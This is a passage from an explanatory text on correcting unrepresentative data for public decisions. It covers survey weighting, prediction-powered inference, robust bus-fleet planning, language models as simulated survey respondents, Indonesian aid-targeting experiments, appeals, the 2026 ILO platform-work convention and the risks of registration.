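Every borrower in the Egyptian experiment eventually repaid, including those whose profits had collapsed. Larger loans led to more late payments than smaller ones, but the extra late fees, 193 pounds per borrower over two years, more than covered what the delays cost ABA. ABA considered the programme a success and expanded it. But according to the earlier version of the paper, the larger loans cost the worst-affected quarter of borrowers about 8,200 pounds a month in profits.

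A model that predicts repayment would rate these borrowers as good customers. Using the terms of the earlier example, in which the lender earns $15 on a repaid loan and loses $85 on a default, suppose two traders apply:

| | Trader A | Trader B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of repayment | 80% | 97% |
| Lender's expected profit | −$5 | +$12 |
| Trader's expected gain | +$300 | −$200 |
| Total | +$295 | −$188 |

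The lender approves B and rejects A, although society would be better off with the opposite decisions. The lender has judged its own profit correctly, so this is a failure of social alignment, not direct alignment. Better repayment data would only make the lender more confident in both decisions.

Loan officers' pay can make this worse. At the time of the experiment, ABA's officers lost their entire bonus if repayment on their loans fell below 97 per cent, which gave them a strong reason to avoid anyone like A. After seeing the results, ABA began to reward officers for the overall profitability of their loans. This lets them take some risks on promising traders, but still gives them no direct reason to refuse B.

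An outside funder could change the decision about A by covering some of the lender's losses. Silatech, a regional foundation, provided a partial guarantee of this kind in Egypt. If a funder paid just over $5 for each loan to a trader like A, the lender would make a small profit and A would expect to gain $300. A guarantee would not protect B, who can repay on time while her business shrinks. To notice that, the lender would have to ask about her profits, as the researchers did 20 and 30 months after the loan.

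## Correcting the data by weighting, sampling and robust optimization

The researchers in Egypt learned how loans affected traders by interviewing them. But interviews cost money, so agencies usually first try to correct the records they already have.

### Weighting records by coverage

*Inverse-probability weighting* divides each record by its coverage probability. In the two-district city, dividing the unmapped district's 4,000 records by 0.1 brings its count up to the full 40,000 commuters, so the optimizer assigns the district 40 of the 100 buses instead of 6.

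The records do not contain the coverage probability, so the planner needs another source for it. If the planner wrongly assumes 0.2, the estimate is 20,000 commuters and the district gets only 25 buses. This reduces total welfare as much as scrapping 5 buses would, while making no correction is as bad as scrapping 38. Assuming 0.05 gives 80,000 commuters and 57 buses, which is as bad as scrapping 6. A guess that is wrong by a factor of two thus prevents most of the loss.

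Interviews can give a better estimate of coverage. If 40 out of 400 randomly chosen residents are in the data, the estimated coverage is 0.1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.13. The district then has between 31,000 and 57,000 commuters and should get 34 to 49 buses.

Statistical offices can also use machine learning to estimate each person's chance of responding from their traits. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) warns that errors in these models can make the usual confidence intervals unreliable.

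Weighted estimates become erratic when coverage is very low. With a coverage probability of 0.001, the district has about 40 records, each standing for 1,000 people, so if six more commuters happened to be recorded, the estimate would rise by 6,000. With a coverage probability of zero, there are no records to weight. Even accurate weights only help if the recorded commuters resemble the missing ones, and they don't when people are missing because they have no bus.

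### Matching known totals

A planner who does not know the coverage probability can choose weights that make the records add up to a census total. If the unmapped district has 40,000 commuters in the census but only 4,000 records in the data, each record gets a weight of 10.

This method reproduces any error in the census. The best population grid in the study of Lagos, Port Harcourt and Nairobi included only 39 per cent of residents in a typical settlement. If the census counted the same share of people in the unmapped district, each record would get a weight of 3.9 and the district would get 21 buses. The weighted records would match the official total, so the planner would have no sign of the mistake.

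Planners can also match totals for several traits at once, such as age, sex and education. They then assume that within each group, the people in the data resemble those who are missing.

### A survey of 400 and a log of 64,000

Suppose the city instead interviews 400 commuters chosen at random from both districts, and 160 of them, or 40 per cent, live in the unmapped one. The 95 per cent margin of error is

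1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 400) = 0.048

or about 5 percentage points. The district would get between 35 and 45 buses. Even at either end of this range, the city would lose only as much welfare as by scrapping half a bus. The original data contain 64,000 commuters, 160 times as many as the survey, but put the unmapped district's share at 6 per cent.

The sample must not come from the incomplete records. Staff could choose random squares on a satellite image, list every dwelling in them and interview people in some of the dwellings. They would have to return in the evening, or the survey would miss people who work all day.

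Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives a formula for the error in an average calculated from any dataset:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the whole population. The *data defect correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between the quantity and whether a person is in the data. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any dataset whose recorded values are correct. In the two-district city, ρ is −0.92, f is 0.64 and σ is 0.49, so the error is −34 percentage points.

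It follows that the dataset is about as accurate as a simple random sample of size

f ÷ ((1 − f) × ρ²)

For the city's 64,000 records, this is about two people.

The city is an extreme case, but in a large population much smaller correlations can also make estimates far less accurate. Meng estimates from a survey on the 2016 US presidential election that the correlation between voting for Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. With this correlation, answers from 1 per cent of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

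Greater coverage can make up for a small bias. With the same correlation, data on 80 per cent of voters would be as accurate as a random sample of 160,000. But *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out that nobody can calculate this correlation from the dataset alone, because it also depends on the people who are missing.

### Large surveys of US vaccination

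In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues applied Meng's formula to three surveys of American adults in early 2021. They could calculate the surveys' errors because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the number of people who had received a first vaccine dose.

| Survey | Responses | Source of respondents | Error in May 2021 |
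|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Addresses with a known email or phone number | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a round | A panel recruited by post from an address list | 4 points |

The Facebook survey put vaccine uptake at 70 per cent when the CDC's figure was 53 per cent, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). In April, the survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave a less accurate estimate than a random sample of 10 people would have. The confidence intervals of the Axios–Ipsos survey included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Axios–Ipsos organizers gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had no connection at home.

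Weighting explains only part of the difference. Delphi–Facebook did not weight its responses by education, and its sample underrepresented people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, by nearly 20 percentage points. But Household Pulse weighted by both education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. Within these groups, vaccinated people were probably more likely to respond.

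A uniform error would not matter much to an optimizer that only compares places, but the Facebook survey also ranked states poorly. In March, the rank correlation between its figures and the CDC's was only 0.31, although it rose to 0.78 by May.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a response from one of the teams, argues that Meng's measure covers only sampling bias and does not show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. This is a reasonable objection to judging a survey by one number. But the Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also overstated the trend.

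### Correcting predictions with a small survey

A random survey of 400 people can divide buses between two districts, but not among 500 neighbourhoods, most of which would have one respondent or none. A model can make predictions for every neighbourhood, but its errors may be systematic. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small survey to correct the average of many predictions:

estimate = average prediction for everyone − average of (prediction − truth) in the survey

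Suppose satellite images show 10,000 buildings in the unmapped district, and a model predicts an average of 2.5 commuters per building. Staff visit 100 buildings at random and find an average of 4.1 commuters, while the model predicted 2.6 for those buildings. The model is therefore 1.5 too low on average, and the corrected estimate is 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 commuters per building, or 40,000 in total. The survey alone would give 41,000, because the sampled buildings happened to be slightly larger than average.

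If the predictions have the right spread and explain a share R² of the variation, n interviews combined with them are about as informative as n ÷ (1 − R²) interviews alone. With the R² of 0.46 from the reconstructed Kenyan model, 400 interviews would be worth about 740. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) finds that even modestly accurate predictions can help when they are cheap and interviews are expensive, and it adapts the method to weighted surveys.

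*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the method is equivalent to one survey statisticians already used. The estimate is valid even if the model is poor, although bad predictions can make it less precise. But the survey must represent the whole population, and the larger file must include everyone. If the satellite software overlooks 3,000 buildings, the method correctly estimates the number of commuters per building but multiplies it by a building count that is 3,000 too low. The method also corrects only averages, so it would not fix a health premium that is too high for a particular household.

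The correction can be too noisy to help if the survey is small. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) tested it on satellite-based wealth maps of Africa. The paper compared areas that had received aid projects with areas that had not, using an asset index from 0 to 100. Shrinkage toward the mean makes differences between such areas look too small.

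The researchers first calculated these differences from real survey data, then checked how closely the maps reproduced them. Uncorrected predictions were off by 0.69 points on average. Prediction-powered inference with new survey data for a tenth of the sample was off by 0.73 points, although its error fell with more data. Tweedie's correction, which uses part of the original survey to estimate and undo the shrinkage, reduced the error to 0.57 points without new interviews.

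Undoing shrinkage works better here than it would for Kenya's premiums because the random errors it magnifies largely cancel out when researchers average over many villages. The correction still relies on an earlier survey, and the pattern of errors may have changed since.

### Where to send interviewers next

A survey is worth paying for only if its results could change a decision. In the bus-route example, the northern route saves 20,000 minutes a day and the southern one saves 10 minutes per passenger, so the south should get the route if it has more than 2,000 passengers. If the planner already knows that the south has between 2,500 and 4,000 passengers, a more precise count would waste money. If the number could be anywhere from 1,000 to 4,000, a count could change the choice.

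When a survey also has to train a model, variety matters as well as size. Betti, Sanni and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping on a Budget*, studied where to collect extra data for satellite maps when some regions cost more to reach. Part of their measure of a model's expected error is the sum over groups of

γ ÷ √n

where γ is a group's share of the population and n is its number of observations in the survey. Suppose the mapped district has 60 per cent of the population and 400 observations, and the unmapped one has 40 per cent and only 25. By this measure, one more observation is worth about 43 times as much in the unmapped district. Interviewers should go there even if each visit costs ten times as much.

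Betti and colleagues tested their approach in simulations. For a map of consumption in India, they started with 2,000 observations from ten states, which gave an R² of 0.13. Spending 2,000 cost units on more observations in the same states raised R² to 0.18. The same budget raised it to 0.29 with clusters chosen at random across the country, and to 0.33 with a sample that balanced the states. The gains were smaller for soil fertility in Togo and close to zero for population density in the United States at similar stages. Many of the differences were within the variation between runs, so the safest conclusion is that spreading interviewers out helps.

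Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, propose sending surveyors where a model is uncertain. Their satellite model predicts the wealth of African neighbourhoods with an R² of 0.75, among the best results for such maps. But its median 90 per cent prediction interval is 28.7 points wide on a scale from 0 to 100. Around the average, an interval that wide includes both households with basic floors and few durable goods and households with televisions and fridges.

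*Conformal prediction* makes the intervals around a model's wealth estimates reliable. It sets aside some surveyed neighbourhoods, checks how far their true wealth falls outside the model's intervals, and adjusts the intervals until they contain the true value as often as intended. Pettersson and colleagues adapt the method to classify neighbourhoods as above or below a poverty line of 20 points. Using the model's best guess would place 20 per cent of poor neighbourhoods above the line. Their version limits this error and the opposite one to 5 per cent each by classifying only 69 per cent of neighbourhoods and leaving the rest undecided.

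An aid programme could then pay the neighbourhoods that are almost certainly poor, exclude those that almost certainly are not, and survey the rest. The researchers simulated this in 17 countries where the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods qualified for aid. Surveying every neighbourhood would have cost the entire budget, while equal payments would have sent three quarters of the money to places that did not qualify. The combined method delivered more aid per eligible recipient than either approach at every limit on exclusion error. A stricter limit reduced the amount because the programme had to conduct more surveys or pay more ineligible places.

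The limit applies to poor neighbourhoods as a whole. Suppose a country has 1,000 of them, including 100 informal settlements. A programme with a 5 per cent limit could exclude 50, all of them informal settlements. Setting a separate limit for settlements would require enough survey data from them. The guarantee also depends on the surveyed neighbourhoods resembling those where the programme operates, so Pettersson and colleagues recommend a small, recent survey in each region.

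### Planning for a range of population sizes

Sometimes a city has to decide before anyone can survey the missing group, but it may still know roughly how large that group could be. Suppose planners estimate from a count of roofs that the unmapped district has between 20,000 and 60,000 commuters. *Robust optimization* chooses the plan whose worst outcome within that range is better than any other plan's. Lee and Nair's study of Abidjan applied this approach to bus lines.

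Under the city's formula, a district's total benefit is N × ln(b), which increases with the number of commuters. The worst case is therefore the smallest population, and a planner who maximizes the worst-case total would give the unmapped district only 25 buses. It makes more sense to minimize *regret*, the welfare lost compared with the best plan for the true population.

The table compares four plans. The last three columns give the size of a correctly divided fleet that would produce the same welfare as each plan, so a plan with no regret scores 100.

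| Plan | Buses, unmapped district | True number is 20,000 | True number is 40,000 | True number is 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use uncorrected records | 6 | 84 | 62 | 48 |
| Assume 20,000 commuters | 25 | 100 | 95 | 87 |
| Minimize the largest regret | 37 | 97 | 100 | 97 |
| Assume 60,000 commuters | 50 | 88 | 98 | 100 |

The plan that minimizes regret puts 37 buses in the unmapped district, and the city never loses more than the equivalent of about 3 buses. Planning for the largest population protects the missing commuters best, but it could make the recorded ones wait much longer. If only 20,000 commuters live in the unmapped district, the mapped district should have 75 buses but would get 50. If waits are inversely proportional to the number of buses, its passengers would wait 50 per cent longer than under the correct plan, compared with 19 per cent longer under the plan that minimizes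 regret.

With a wider range, this protection leaves a larger worst-case loss. Without the count of roofs, the planner might know only that the number of commuters lies between the 4,000 on record and 60,000. The plan with the smallest regret would then assign 26 buses to the unmapped district and could lose as much as scrapping 12 buses would. Counting roofs would reduce this worst-case loss by about 9 buses, so it is probably worth doing.

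A range can also help when the coverage probability is zero, because roofs are visible even where nobody has a phone. But some ranges, such as the one for defaults among all LendingClub applicants, are too wide to support a decision.

### Language models as survey respondents

Some researchers have tried to replace missing interviews with *simulated respondents*. They give a language model a profile, such as a 34-year-old woman in rural Ethiopia with a primary education, and ask it to answer survey questions as that person would.

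*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' predictions of life satisfaction with the answers of 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models predicted each person's satisfaction from traits such as income, health and country of residence. Their average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression fitted to real answers. Errors tended to be larger in poorer countries with less internet access, and for people with very low satisfaction.

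The models also understated the differences between countries. After adjusting for personal traits, countries' actual life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the US level to 1.0 above it, but the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the US level. The models placed Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe only modestly below average, although these countries had the lowest adjusted scores.

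Satisfaction rises more steeply with income in poorer countries, but the models predicted nearly the same relationship everywhere. An optimizer that used these predictions would therefore undervalue cash payments in poorer countries.

These four models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old, but two newer studies found similar problems. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) finds that models still understate how much well-being varies, although they largely preserve its relationship with social and economic factors. In the benchmark from *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), no language model did better than the strongest baseline fitted to human data, and all of them did much worse on questions about values in different cultures.

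GeoPoll's 2024 report *What do Bots Eat for Breakfast* compared simulated answers with a telephone survey in Kenya. In a post about the test, GeoPoll reports errors in the simulated answers on unemployment, use of online platforms and household make-up. The company sells surveys, so it has an interest in this result. A telephone survey also omits people without phones, so simulated answers could match it perfectly and still be wrong about them.

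Checking simulated answers for a group requires real answers from that group. Pataranutaporn and colleagues' results suggest that models make larger errors about places with little written about them online, so a model that works well in a settlement researchers have surveyed may work less well in one they have not. Adding research findings from underrepresented settings to the models' instructions improved predictions substantially, but this method depends on research already done in those settings.

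A city that interviewed 400 residents to check a model could use their answers directly or combine them with simulated answers through prediction-powered inference. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) shows with US data that some human answers are enough to correct simulated averages, even though individuals remain hard to predict. The benefit depends on how accurate the simulation is. If it explains 10 per cent of the variation in residents' answers, the 400 interviews give an estimate about as precise as 444 would without the simulation.

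## Consultation, appeals and the risks of being recorded

A city that corrects its count can learn that 40,000 commuters live in the unmapped district, but not whether they would prefer a fast bus to the centre or a slow one that stops at the clinic. Aid programmes have a similar problem, because governments usually define poverty as low consumption, while residents may judge need differently. Two experiments in Indonesia tested what happens when residents rank one another and when they must apply for aid themselves.

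### Neighbours who rank one another

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, worked with the Indonesian government in 640 neighbourhoods of about 54 households each. Each neighbourhood had a fixed number of one-off payments of 30,000 rupiah (about $3, slightly more than a day's wage). In a random third of the neighbourhoods, officials chose the recipients with a proxy means test based on 49 indicators. In another third, residents chose them at a meeting. A facilitator hung a string across the room to represent the range from poorest to richest, and residents decided where to place a card for each household. In the remaining neighbourhoods, residents ranked every household and officials then applied the means test only to those near the bottom of the ranking.

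The researchers had measured consumption beforehand. They counted a mistake whenever a poor household got nothing or a household above the poverty line got money.

| | Proxy means test | Residents' ranking | Ranking, then test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households classified wrongly | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Poor households left out | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Complaint cards per neighbourhood | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
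| Neighbourhood heads who found the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Cost per neighbourhood, including residents' time | $153 | $110 | $213 |

Residents made slightly more mistakes than the test did, mostly about households near the poverty line, but they identified the very poorest about as well as the test did. They did much better than community meetings in Bangladesh, which found only half as many poor households as a proxy means test. Part of the difference may be that each Indonesian neighbourhood had a fixed number of payments, which stopped the test from moving money to poorer neighbourhoods. Alatas and colleagues calculate that without this restriction, the test's error rate would have been 6 percentage points lower than the residents'.

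Many of the residents' "mistakes" seem to reflect a different objective. Their rankings correlated more strongly than the test with households' own ratings of their poverty (0.45 versus 0.34), but less strongly with consumption (0.39 versus 0.45). Among households with equal consumption, residents ranked those headed by widows about 11 percentile points poorer and relatives of local leaders 5 points better off, perhaps because leaders' relatives can get help in a bad year. Residents also knew things about their neighbours' consumption that the 49 indicators did not capture, so ignorance is probably not the main explanation.

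A common worry is that local leaders will steer money to their families. To test this, the researchers restricted half the meetings to at most seven people chosen by the neighbourhood head. These meetings made no more mistakes than the open ones. Leaders and their relatives were also about 7 percentage points less likely to receive money under the residents' ranking than under the proxy means test. But the payment was only $3. Indonesia's national cash programme had paid about $10 a month, and leaders might try harder to influence who gets that much.

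Far fewer households attended the small meetings than the open ones, but residents were equally satisfied with both. They may have cared more about having the decision made locally, or about the list it produced, than about taking part. Satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the poorest residents had a say.

Neighbours can also overlook people. At one meeting, residents could not rank 19 of the 67 households. All 19 lived in a boarding house. Such cases were rare, but the researchers had prepared the cards from a new census of each neighbourhood. If a programme used an old register instead, residents would have to notice who was missing before they could rank them.

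### Making people apply

*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) describes the second experiment, which took place in 400 villages and concerned PKH, a programme that paid very poor families about $130 a year for six years. In half the villages, families had to travel a few kilometres to a registration site, queue and take a proxy means test, losing about half a day's work. In the other half, officials followed their usual procedure of visiting households that appeared in earlier surveys or that local leaders suggested, and enrolling those that passed the same test.

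Recipients in the application villages consumed 21 per cent less per person than recipients in the other villages, and the very poorest households were twice as likely to receive money. This was partly because families whom officials would not have visited could apply, and partly because richer families mostly stayed away, expecting to fail. A family with a 40 per cent chance of passing can expect 0.4 × $780 = $312 from applying, while a family with a 0.5 per cent chance can expect about $4, which may not cover the bus fare and a morning's lost earnings.

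Households that applied had lower consumption than those with similar recorded assets that did not, so the decision to apply also indicated poverty that the test did not measure. The researchers estimate that even if officials had interviewed every household, the recipients would have been less poor than those selected through applications.

Only about 60 per cent of the very poorest households applied. Some may not have heard about the programme or been well enough to travel. Others may have expected to fail, since even the poorest families rarely had more than a 40 per cent chance of passing. When the researchers moved registration sites further away, fewer people applied, but rich and poor families dropped out in roughly equal proportions. A government that makes applying harder may therefore lose poor applicants without raising the share of applicants who are poor.

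### Setting the rule instead of ranking people

Neighbours can help set the rule an algorithm follows, even though they cannot rank everyone in a city. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this in *WeBuildAI* with a Pittsburgh non-profit that sends donated food to organizations such as food pantries. The non-profit's algorithm had to choose between short trips for volunteers and longer trips to places with greater need.

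Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organizations took part. The researchers showed each participant pairs of possible recipients that differed in traits such as distance, poverty rate and time since the last donation, and asked which should get the food. They used these choices to train a model of each participant's preferences. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and then decided whether the rule or the model represented them better. When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings with a *Borda count*, which gives them more points for higher places.

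With three possible recipients, a model gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third. Suppose two volunteers' models rank a nearby pantry first, a shelter second and a distant church third, while a staff member's model ranks them in reverse. The pantry wins with 4 points, against 3 for the shelter and 2 for the church. If two families who eat at the church also had models, with the same ranking as the staff member's, the church would win with 6 points, against 5 for the shelter and 4 for the pantry.

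The families who ate the food were not one of the four groups, so they depended on organizations to speak for them. An organization unknown to the non-profit could not receive any votes. The project also gave the groups unequal voting power, with the largest share going to the non-profit's staff. Lee and colleagues report that the resulting algorithm distributed donations more fairly and that participants felt their models represented them. This is encouraging evidence about the participants, who needed the time to attend several sessions.

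### Appeals without documents

Consultation shapes a rule before anyone applies it, while an appeal lets one person challenge the result. Many appeals depend on documents, but a street vendor may have no payslip to show that her income is lower than a model predicts.

An appeal can work for her if a reviewer accepts other evidence, such as a home visit or neighbours' testimony, and can overrule the score. She also needs to know which facts about her the model used, so she can point out that the fridge in her record belongs to her landlord. She must also be able to appeal in person or through someone she trusts, in a language she speaks.

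The appeal also has to be cheap. Suppose an insurer overcharges her by $1 a month, an appeal would cost her $3 in lost earnings, and one appeal in five succeeds. She can expect to recover 0.2 × $12 = $2.40 over a year, which is less than the $3 cost, so it makes sense for her not to appeal. The insurer would then have no complaint on record and might conclude that her premium was correct.

The first Indonesian experiment shows how little complaints can reveal about errors. Staff posted the list of recipients in public places such as food stalls and mosques, next to a box and anonymous complaint cards. People could fill in a card without an identity document, and could report that a poor neighbour was missing from the list. Under the proxy means test, an average neighbourhood had about 16 misclassified households (30 per cent of 54) but fewer than two complaint cards. Under the residents'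 ranking, it had about 18 misclassified households and 0.6 cards. An official who judged accuracy by complaints would think the ranking had prevented most of the errors, although by the government's own definition it had slightly increased them.

Complaints are also an unreliable guide to where errors occur. Suppose a programme wrongly rejects 1,000 people in an informal settlement and 200 in a wealthier district. If 2 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second complain, the programme receives 20 complaints from the settlement and 40 from the district. An optimizer that assigns reviewers in proportion to complaints would send twice as many to the district as to the settlement, even though the district had only a fifth as many errors.

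The programme cannot tell from complaints alone how likely each group is to complain, so it would learn more by rechecking a random sample of rejected applications. In one Indonesian province, the researchers interviewed randomly chosen households after the payments, and 57 per cent of those in neighbourhoods that used the proxy means test said the list had left out a poor household. Rechecking would still miss anyone who never applied, so a programme would also need to interview some non-applicants.

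### The ILO convention on platform work

A new treaty may soon give workers on digital platforms an international right to challenge some automated decisions. The ILO's annual conference adopted the treaty, Convention No. 193, on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch (2026) calls it the first global treaty with binding labour standards for gig work, and cites a World Bank estimate that 435 million people earn income through labour platforms.

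The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) applies to platform workers "whether they are in the formal or informal economy", including the self-employed. It would therefore cover a ride-hailing driver who has never filed a tax return, but not a minibus driver who queues at a terminal in Lagos, because no digital platform organizes that work. It also gives no rights to passengers whose neighbourhoods a platform has blocked. Governments can exclude "limited categories" of workers or platforms where special problems arise, but they must first consult employers' and workers' organizations and later explain the exclusion to the ILO.

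Three articles deal with automated systems. Before the work begins, platforms must tell workers and their representatives that they use such systems to monitor work or make decisions, and how far this affects working conditions or access to work (Article 13). Governments must ensure that platforms use the systems responsibly and in line with fundamental labour rights (Article 14). Workers can request a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their working arrangements and access to work. They can also request a review of an automated decision that withholds money they are owed, suspends or deactivates their account, or ends their engagement (Article 15). Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement" in these processes.

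The right to a review is narrower than the right to an explanation. An Uber driver in the UK whose hourly pay fell under dynamic pricing has still received every amount due, so Article 15 would not clearly entitle the driver to a review. A person a platform refuses to sign up may have no rights under Article 15 either, because the convention defines a platform worker as someone already "employed or engaged". The rule has one advantage over Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It applies when an automated system generates a decision, whereas Article 22 focuses on decisions based *solely* on automated processing, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*.

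The convention leaves a great deal to national law:

- **Pay.** Only workers in an employment relationship must receive the minimum wage. Governments need only consider extending it to others. The text also does not say whether waiting for a request counts as working time.
- **Reviews.** Governments decide which decisions are significant and how much human involvement is appropriate.
- **Secrecy.** Governments must protect platforms' "commercially sensitive information", a term the convention does not define.

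The last point could weaken the right to an explanation. Derechos Digitales' *New ILO convention recognizes AI as a tool for labor management* (2026) warns that platforms could use the clause to keep their algorithms secret. The ILO had planned a non-binding recommendation with detailed guidance, but negotiators ran out of time to finish it.

Even strong rights can be hard for workers to use. Spain requires companies to disclose the rules behind their algorithms to workers' representatives, but a trade unionist writing in Bot Populi reports that unions and labour inspectors there lack the expertise to make full use of the law. Informal workers often have no union to help them understand an explanation.

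The convention will enter into force twelve months after two countries ratify it, so it cannot bind any government before June 2027. Ratification campaigns have only just started. On 7 September, a union delegation asked the Mauritian labour minister to ratify it, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. The United States and New Zealand voted against the convention, and Bangladesh, Chile and the UK were among those that abstained. Indonesia and Mexico voted in favour.

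### Reasons to stay off the record

Article 8 of the convention calls for governments to make platform work more formal, including by registering self-employed workers. Registration can give workers access to social security, but it also makes them easier to tax and, if they are migrants without permits, easier to deport.

The political scientist James Scott developed this concern into a general argument in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). States cannot easily tax, conscript or control people they cannot identify, so over the centuries they introduced permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers. Scott calls the result *legibility*. Officials recorded what they needed and ignored the rest, then often tried to make society resemble their simplified records. In Scott's account, the worst disasters occurred when an authoritarian government was very confident in its plans and society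 was too weak to resist. He accepts that states also need legibility to help people, for example through relief or vaccination.

Some harms have followed directly from counts and registers. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), by the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson, discusses the internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War. The US Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans, without names, for areas as small as city blocks, and the army used these counts to plan the removal of more than 110,000 people.

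In a more recent case, the UN refugee agency and the government of Bangladesh registered Rohingya refugees, who had fled Myanmar, and gave them cards they needed to obtain aid. In 2021, Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had passed details of at least 830,000 refugees to Myanmar so that Myanmar could check who could return. Many of the refugees it interviewed had not understood that this would happen, and some went into hiding when they learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return. The agency said it had explained the purpose and obtained consent, but refugees who needed the cards to get food were hardly free to refuse.

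People can therefore have good reason to avoid being recorded. Suppose registration would bring a market trader benefits worth $60 a year but raise her annual risk of eviction from 2 to 5 per cent. If eviction would cost her $3,000 in lost housing and stock, the extra risk has an expected cost of $90 a year (0.03 × $3,000), so she is better off unregistered. Traders with secure homes would register while those most at risk of eviction would not, so the data would be missing not at random.

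However, staying off the record does not always protect people. City officials can see an informal settlement from the street or in satellite images, and can send bulldozers without knowing who lives there. Residents may then need a record to prove they lived there and claim compensation, as families displaced by reservoirs often do.

### Comparing safeguards

Data producers sometimes protect people by making locations less precise. Li and colleagues write that mapmakers may need to obscure the exact boundaries of slums to protect residents' privacy, and their map uses large cells. The household surveys it is based on also shift their published coordinates at random, by up to 2 km in towns and usually up to 5 km in the countryside. A surveyed urban neighbourhood could therefore be anywhere in a circle of about 12.6 square kilometres.

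This protects the people who answered the survey, but blurring a settlement's boundaries gives little protection against a government with its own satellite images. Blurring is more useful for hiding traits that images do not show, such as residents' incomes or ethnicity.

The table compares it with other safeguards.

| Safeguard | What a city can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count people without names | Divide buses between districts | Detailed counts can still guide an eviction or a round-up |
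| Blur locations | Divide a budget between regions | Too imprecise for local services |
| Restrict data to one purpose by law | Pay individuals and plan local services | A later government can change or ignore the law |
| Delete records after use | Make the current round of payments | Reviewers cannot check old decisions |
| Let residents hold the data | Use whatever residents agree to share | Local leaders may decide for everyone |

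The best safeguard depends on the decision the data are for. A city can divide its fleet among districts using a count for each, so it has no reason to collect names. A cash programme has to know whom to pay, so legal limits and deletion matter more. The ILO convention gives platform workers both. It bars further processing that conflicts with their rights under the convention, and lets them request the erasure of their data, subject to national laws on how long companies must keep the data.

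Legal limits are weakest in an emergency. In 1942, the US Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records for the duration of the war. Deleting records protects people even if the law changes, but it can conflict with appeals. A family that asks why it received nothing last year needs the record of that decision. A programme could keep each record until the appeal deadline has passed and then delete it.

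Residents can also do the counting themselves, as the federation members did when they counted doors in Lagos, Port Harcourt and Nairobi. Residents can then share the total with the transport department but withhold the list of households. The arrangement depends on whether the people who hold the list represent tenants and recent arrivals as well as established residents.

A city can also reduce the danger that makes people avoid its records. Suppose it promised before a count not to evict anyone without rehousing them. If the trader believed that this limited her extra risk to 1 percentage point, registering would cost her $30 a year instead of $90, and the $60 in benefits would make it worthwhile. A city that had recently broken such a promise would find it much harder to persuade her.
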